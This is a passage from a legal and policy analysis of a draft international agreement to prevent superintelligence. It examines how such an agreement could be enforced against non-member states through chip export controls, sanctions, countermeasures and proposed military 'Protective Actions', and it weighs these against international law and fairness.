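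Article I also allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Suppose Midland, the state with large data centres that refused inspection, already has 50,000 such chips. Keeping them does not breach the agreement, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention the agreement creates no duties for Midland. The members can only promise one another not to sell it more. Article X requires a country to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but a non-member may lawfully refuse. The draft encourages members to look for dangerous projects in non-member countries but does not require them to.

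Some outsiders may be willing to follow the rules. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status makes joining treaties hard. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. Their draft treaty has no general rule like the Montreal Protocol's, which lets any outsider trade normally if it complies.

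The definitions in Article II create a more serious problem because they require members to assume that any unauthorised AI development above the agreement's limits aims at superintelligence. The limit for a new training run is 10²⁴ computing operations, and Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that. If a non-party trained a similar model to help its hospitals, members would have to treat that state as trying to build superintelligence. The International Court of Justice also put a burden of proof on states outside the climate treaties, but it asked them to show that they were following customary law that already bound them. Members of an AI agreement cannot impose such a burden on non-members by adopting a definition.

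### Chips and inducements

Under Article VI, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-parties. They would also need permission to sell non-parties any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including ordinary phone processors. Members could trade those other chips freely among themselves. Non-parties could still rent supervised AI chips in member countries, although Scher and colleagues note that members could ban this too.

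These refusals would hurt because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. In a post about states outside the agreement, MIRI adds that chips wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider's existing stock would gradually lose value.

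A state has no general duty to sell to other states, so it can refuse to supply an outsider that has broken no obligation. In *Nicaragua*, the 1986 judgment on American support for the contras, the International Court of Justice considered the United States' decisions to end aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90 per cent and impose a trade embargo. The court held that these measures did not violate the customary ban on intervening in another state's affairs. But it found that the embargo broke a 1956 treaty in which the two countries had promised each other freedom of commerce.

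Current World Trade Organization (WTO) rules would be the main obstacle to export bans against states that stay out. They restrict such bans but make an exception for essential security interests. Members would probably rely on that exception, and a ban on advanced AI chips would fit it better than a ban on phone processors. WTO panels have held that they can review such claims, and in 2022 one rejected the United States' security defence of its steel tariffs.

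Treaty members can be morally justified in refusing to sell AI chips to an outsider even if it owes them nothing for the benefits it gets from the treaty. A shopkeeper may likewise refuse to sell explosives to someone who won't say where he plans to use them. Refusing to sell phone processors needs a further reason. If members fear that a country could repurpose the processors to train AI, they should be willing to sell them to an outsider that accepts inspections. If they still refuse, they are punishing it for not joining.

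MIRI also wants to make membership attractive. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with technology and costs. Offering help needs no special justification, but some of this offer only returns what the agreement would take away. A country that buys AI chips freely today would lose that option when the agreement began and regain part of it by joining. The same complaint appears in Guzman's harsher reading of how developing countries came to accept the WTO's rules on intellectual property.

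### Sanctions and the need for a breach

For cases where inducements fail, MIRI's proposals include trade restrictions, bans on importing AI services, visa bans and asset restrictions. Many of these would count as retorsion, which is unfriendly but lawful. For example, a state may usually decide which foreigners to admit. But some measures need a legal excuse. Freezing a foreign central bank's reserves may violate the immunity that states owe one another's property, and suspending an air-traffic treaty breaches it unless the treaty allows suspension.

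The usual excuse is that they are countermeasures against a breach of international law. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a countermeasure must also aim to make the other state comply, and it must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The state taking it must normally first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, and must end the countermeasure once the breach ends. If the other state turns out to have broken no rule, the countermeasure is itself unlawful.

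Westland, the state that accepts the danger and keeps building, does not breach an agreement it never joined. Its critics would need another rule, such as the customary duty to prevent significant harm to other countries. They could argue that Westland violates this duty if it lets a company take a 5 per cent risk of worldwide catastrophe without serious precautions. The argument is plausible, but no international court has accepted it for AI. In the climate case, the Court could rely on long-standing environmental law and a scientific consensus, neither of which exists for AI. Even if a court extended the duty to AI, the duty might require only careful testing and supervision, not the limits the agreement's members prefer.

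Countermeasures would be easier to justify against a state that joined and later left. Article XV requires a departing member to give a year's notice and, in that time, to remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips. A state that left with its clusters intact would break that obligation. Joining and then leaving is therefore legally riskier than never joining. This makes the agreement harder to abandon, but it also gives a cautious government a reason to stay out.

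A state may also plead necessity, which can excuse the breach of an obligation even towards a state that has done nothing unlawful. The breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected this plea from Hungary, which had abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube because it feared environmental damage. The Court accepted that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but found the dangers Hungary feared too uncertain. A state also cannot plead necessity if it helped to create the emergency, which would be a problem for the United States and China, whose companies lead AI development.

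### Cyber and military action

Article XII of the draft allows "Protective Actions". A member may use cyber or military means to stop anyone, member or not, if there is credible evidence that they are trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement's limits. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and should be a last resort. Members must publicly explain its purpose and targets, limit harm to civilians where practical, and stop once the threat has ended. They may not use it to annex territory or change a government.

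The three versions grant nearly the same powers, but MIRI describes those powers more cautiously in the summary. In the summary, the agreement "acknowledges the right of states" to carry out narrow operations, and force is allowed only in emergencies or after the alternatives are exhausted. The November text requires members only to try other approaches first, and they may skip that step in "time-sensitive situations".

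The drafters appeal to self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. The Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, with two exceptions: the Security Council may authorise force, and a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept a right to act just before an attack. The classic test for this right comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, insisted that the need for self-defence be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

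Training an AI model does not normally meet that test. The developer attacks nobody, other governments usually have time to negotiate, and the feared catastrophe may never happen. A system that was already attacking another country's power grid would come closer to meeting it. Supporters of Article XII could answer that waiting for a superintelligence to attack would mean waiting until nobody could stop it. That is a serious argument for changing the law, but it does not describe current law.

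Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, along with Stuxnet, a computer attack that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges. These cases show that states sometimes attack another state's nuclear programme, but not that doing so is lawful. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

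The agreement could not change this for holdouts. Members would promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but a holdout would not have promised this, and the Charter overrides conflicting treaties. If a member unlawfully bombed a holdout's data centres, the holdout could itself claim self-defence under Article 51. Computer sabotage that does as much physical damage as a bomb probably counts as force too. Less destructive sabotage may still violate the holdout's sovereignty, so it would usually need the same legal excuses as an otherwise unlawful sanction.

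Lawful force against a state that stays out requires the Security Council's approval, and an obligation of fair play cannot replace it. The draft includes an appeal to the Council among the steps that come before Protective Actions. If the United States and China led the coalition, neither would be likely to veto action against a smaller holdout, although Britain, France or Russia still could.

### Starting without the superpowers

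Under another proposal, middle powers would form a coalition without the United States or China, then try to prevent any country, including those two, from building superintelligence. The coalition could use MIRI's verification rules, but the proposal focuses on how to make other countries join. Members would take on few burdens until enough countries had signed to give the coalition leverage. Trade restrictions on outsiders would then make membership more attractive as the coalition grew. Eventually, each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, so both might prefer cooperation to a race.

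The entry threshold is a sensible response to the risk that small clubs may never grow. The ten-state climate club needed seven members before its tariffs worked. With a threshold of seven, the first six states could sign without imposing tariffs until a seventh joined.

A middle power without a frontier developer can strongly object to having risk imposed on it, because it did little to create the danger. Its fair-play claim is much weaker, because the United States gains little safety when countries that were not close to building superintelligence hold back. But the coalition can withhold its own goods, within the limits of trade law, without relying on either claim.

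The coalition's main weakness is bargaining power. The Netherlands and South Korea control important parts of the chip supply chain, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that middle powers cannot match the United States or China across the whole range of AI technology. The United States could also threaten members one at a time, as it did over the shipping rules. Heavy penalties for defecting might hold the coalition together once it existed, but they would also make countries more hesitant to join.

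Forethought, a research organisation, considers how middle powers could use the same leverage to gain access to AI. They would keep supplying the United States with advanced chips in return for the use of its best systems. Their bargaining power would come from being able to sell to China instead, which Forethought admits is far outside what governments now consider. To make sure the United States kept its promise, they might even demand the power to shut down American data centres. This bargain needs no sanctions or force, but it would not slow AI development and might speed it up.

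States could use a similar bargain to obtain restraint. In the model of five developers, Westland gains a net 2 points by building after the other four have stopped. If each of the four gave it benefits worth 0.6 points, it would receive 2.4 and do better by stopping, while each of them would avoid a 5-point risk. Lowland, which puts the danger at only 0.1 per cent, would want more than 6.9 points, or about 1.75 from each. The four would still come out ahead, and they wouldn't have to convince Lowland that its estimate was wrong.

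Incentives alone avoid most of the legal problems and can work even when governments disagree about the danger. But the fair-play principle already requires Westland to show restraint, so the coalition would be paying it to do its duty. If Westland profited from stopping, other states might start AI projects to be paid to end them. The coalition could reduce this temptation by offering benefits to every state that accepted the limits, including those that had never tried to build superintelligence.

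### Objections to enforcement

A body that authorises force against outsiders may be lenient with its own leading members. Under Article XII, the council reviews whether each Protective Action was justified. In the November version, it decides by consensus, so it could not rule against an American airstrike unless the United States agreed. In the book's draft, the United States would have one vote out of fifteen. In both versions, only members can use the complaints procedure, so a non-party bombed by mistake could not. Public explanations and limits on targets would make abuse easier to see, but the government that acted would still write the explanation.

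Critics can also object that the agreement would preserve the leaders' advantage. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead over time, but a late developer could remain dependent even after joining. Members could buy AI chips fairly easily, but they would need approval from both the United States and China to buy the machines that make them. The drafters propose this restriction because a country might join, build its own chip industry and then leave. That fear is reasonable, but either leading country could leave too. Guaranteed supplies and a seat on the council would make the restriction easier to accept.

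The drafters answer concerns about escalation by saying that clear threats deter dangerous projects and that rules help prevent misuse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states might come to threaten one another's AI projects with sabotage even without an agreement, and leaves open whether they should write such a system into a treaty. It also proposes early agreements against secrecy, such as a ban on data centres in bunkers or submarines. These would be useful either way, because a government is less likely to attack a project it can see is harmless.

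Deterrence may still fail. MIRI presents the treatment of North Korea and Iran as a model, but sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, as Scher and colleagues concede. MIRI also recognises that a state might rush to finish a superintelligence before others could stop it. A threat of airstrikes could make it rush even more.

The evidence of danger is also disputed. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system, so states should set cautious limits, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. These arguments are a good reason for states to limit their own projects and be careful about selling chips, but a much weaker reason to bomb a country whose government sincerely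 disagrees, especially if the main evidence is that it trained a model above the agreed limit.

An invented example shows how much depends on these estimates. Suppose an airstrike would reduce the risk of a catastrophe from 5 to 1 per cent but carry a 2 per cent risk of starting a war that kills 300 million people. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million, the strike would prevent 4 million expected deaths and cause 6 million. If it would kill all 8 billion people on Earth, the strike would prevent 320 million. But then even a strike that reduced the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point would prevent more expected deaths than it caused, 8 million against 6 million. A government that reasoned this way could go to war over almost any suspicion, which is a strong reason to require solid evidence and an urgent threat before anyone uses force, however terrible the feared outcome.
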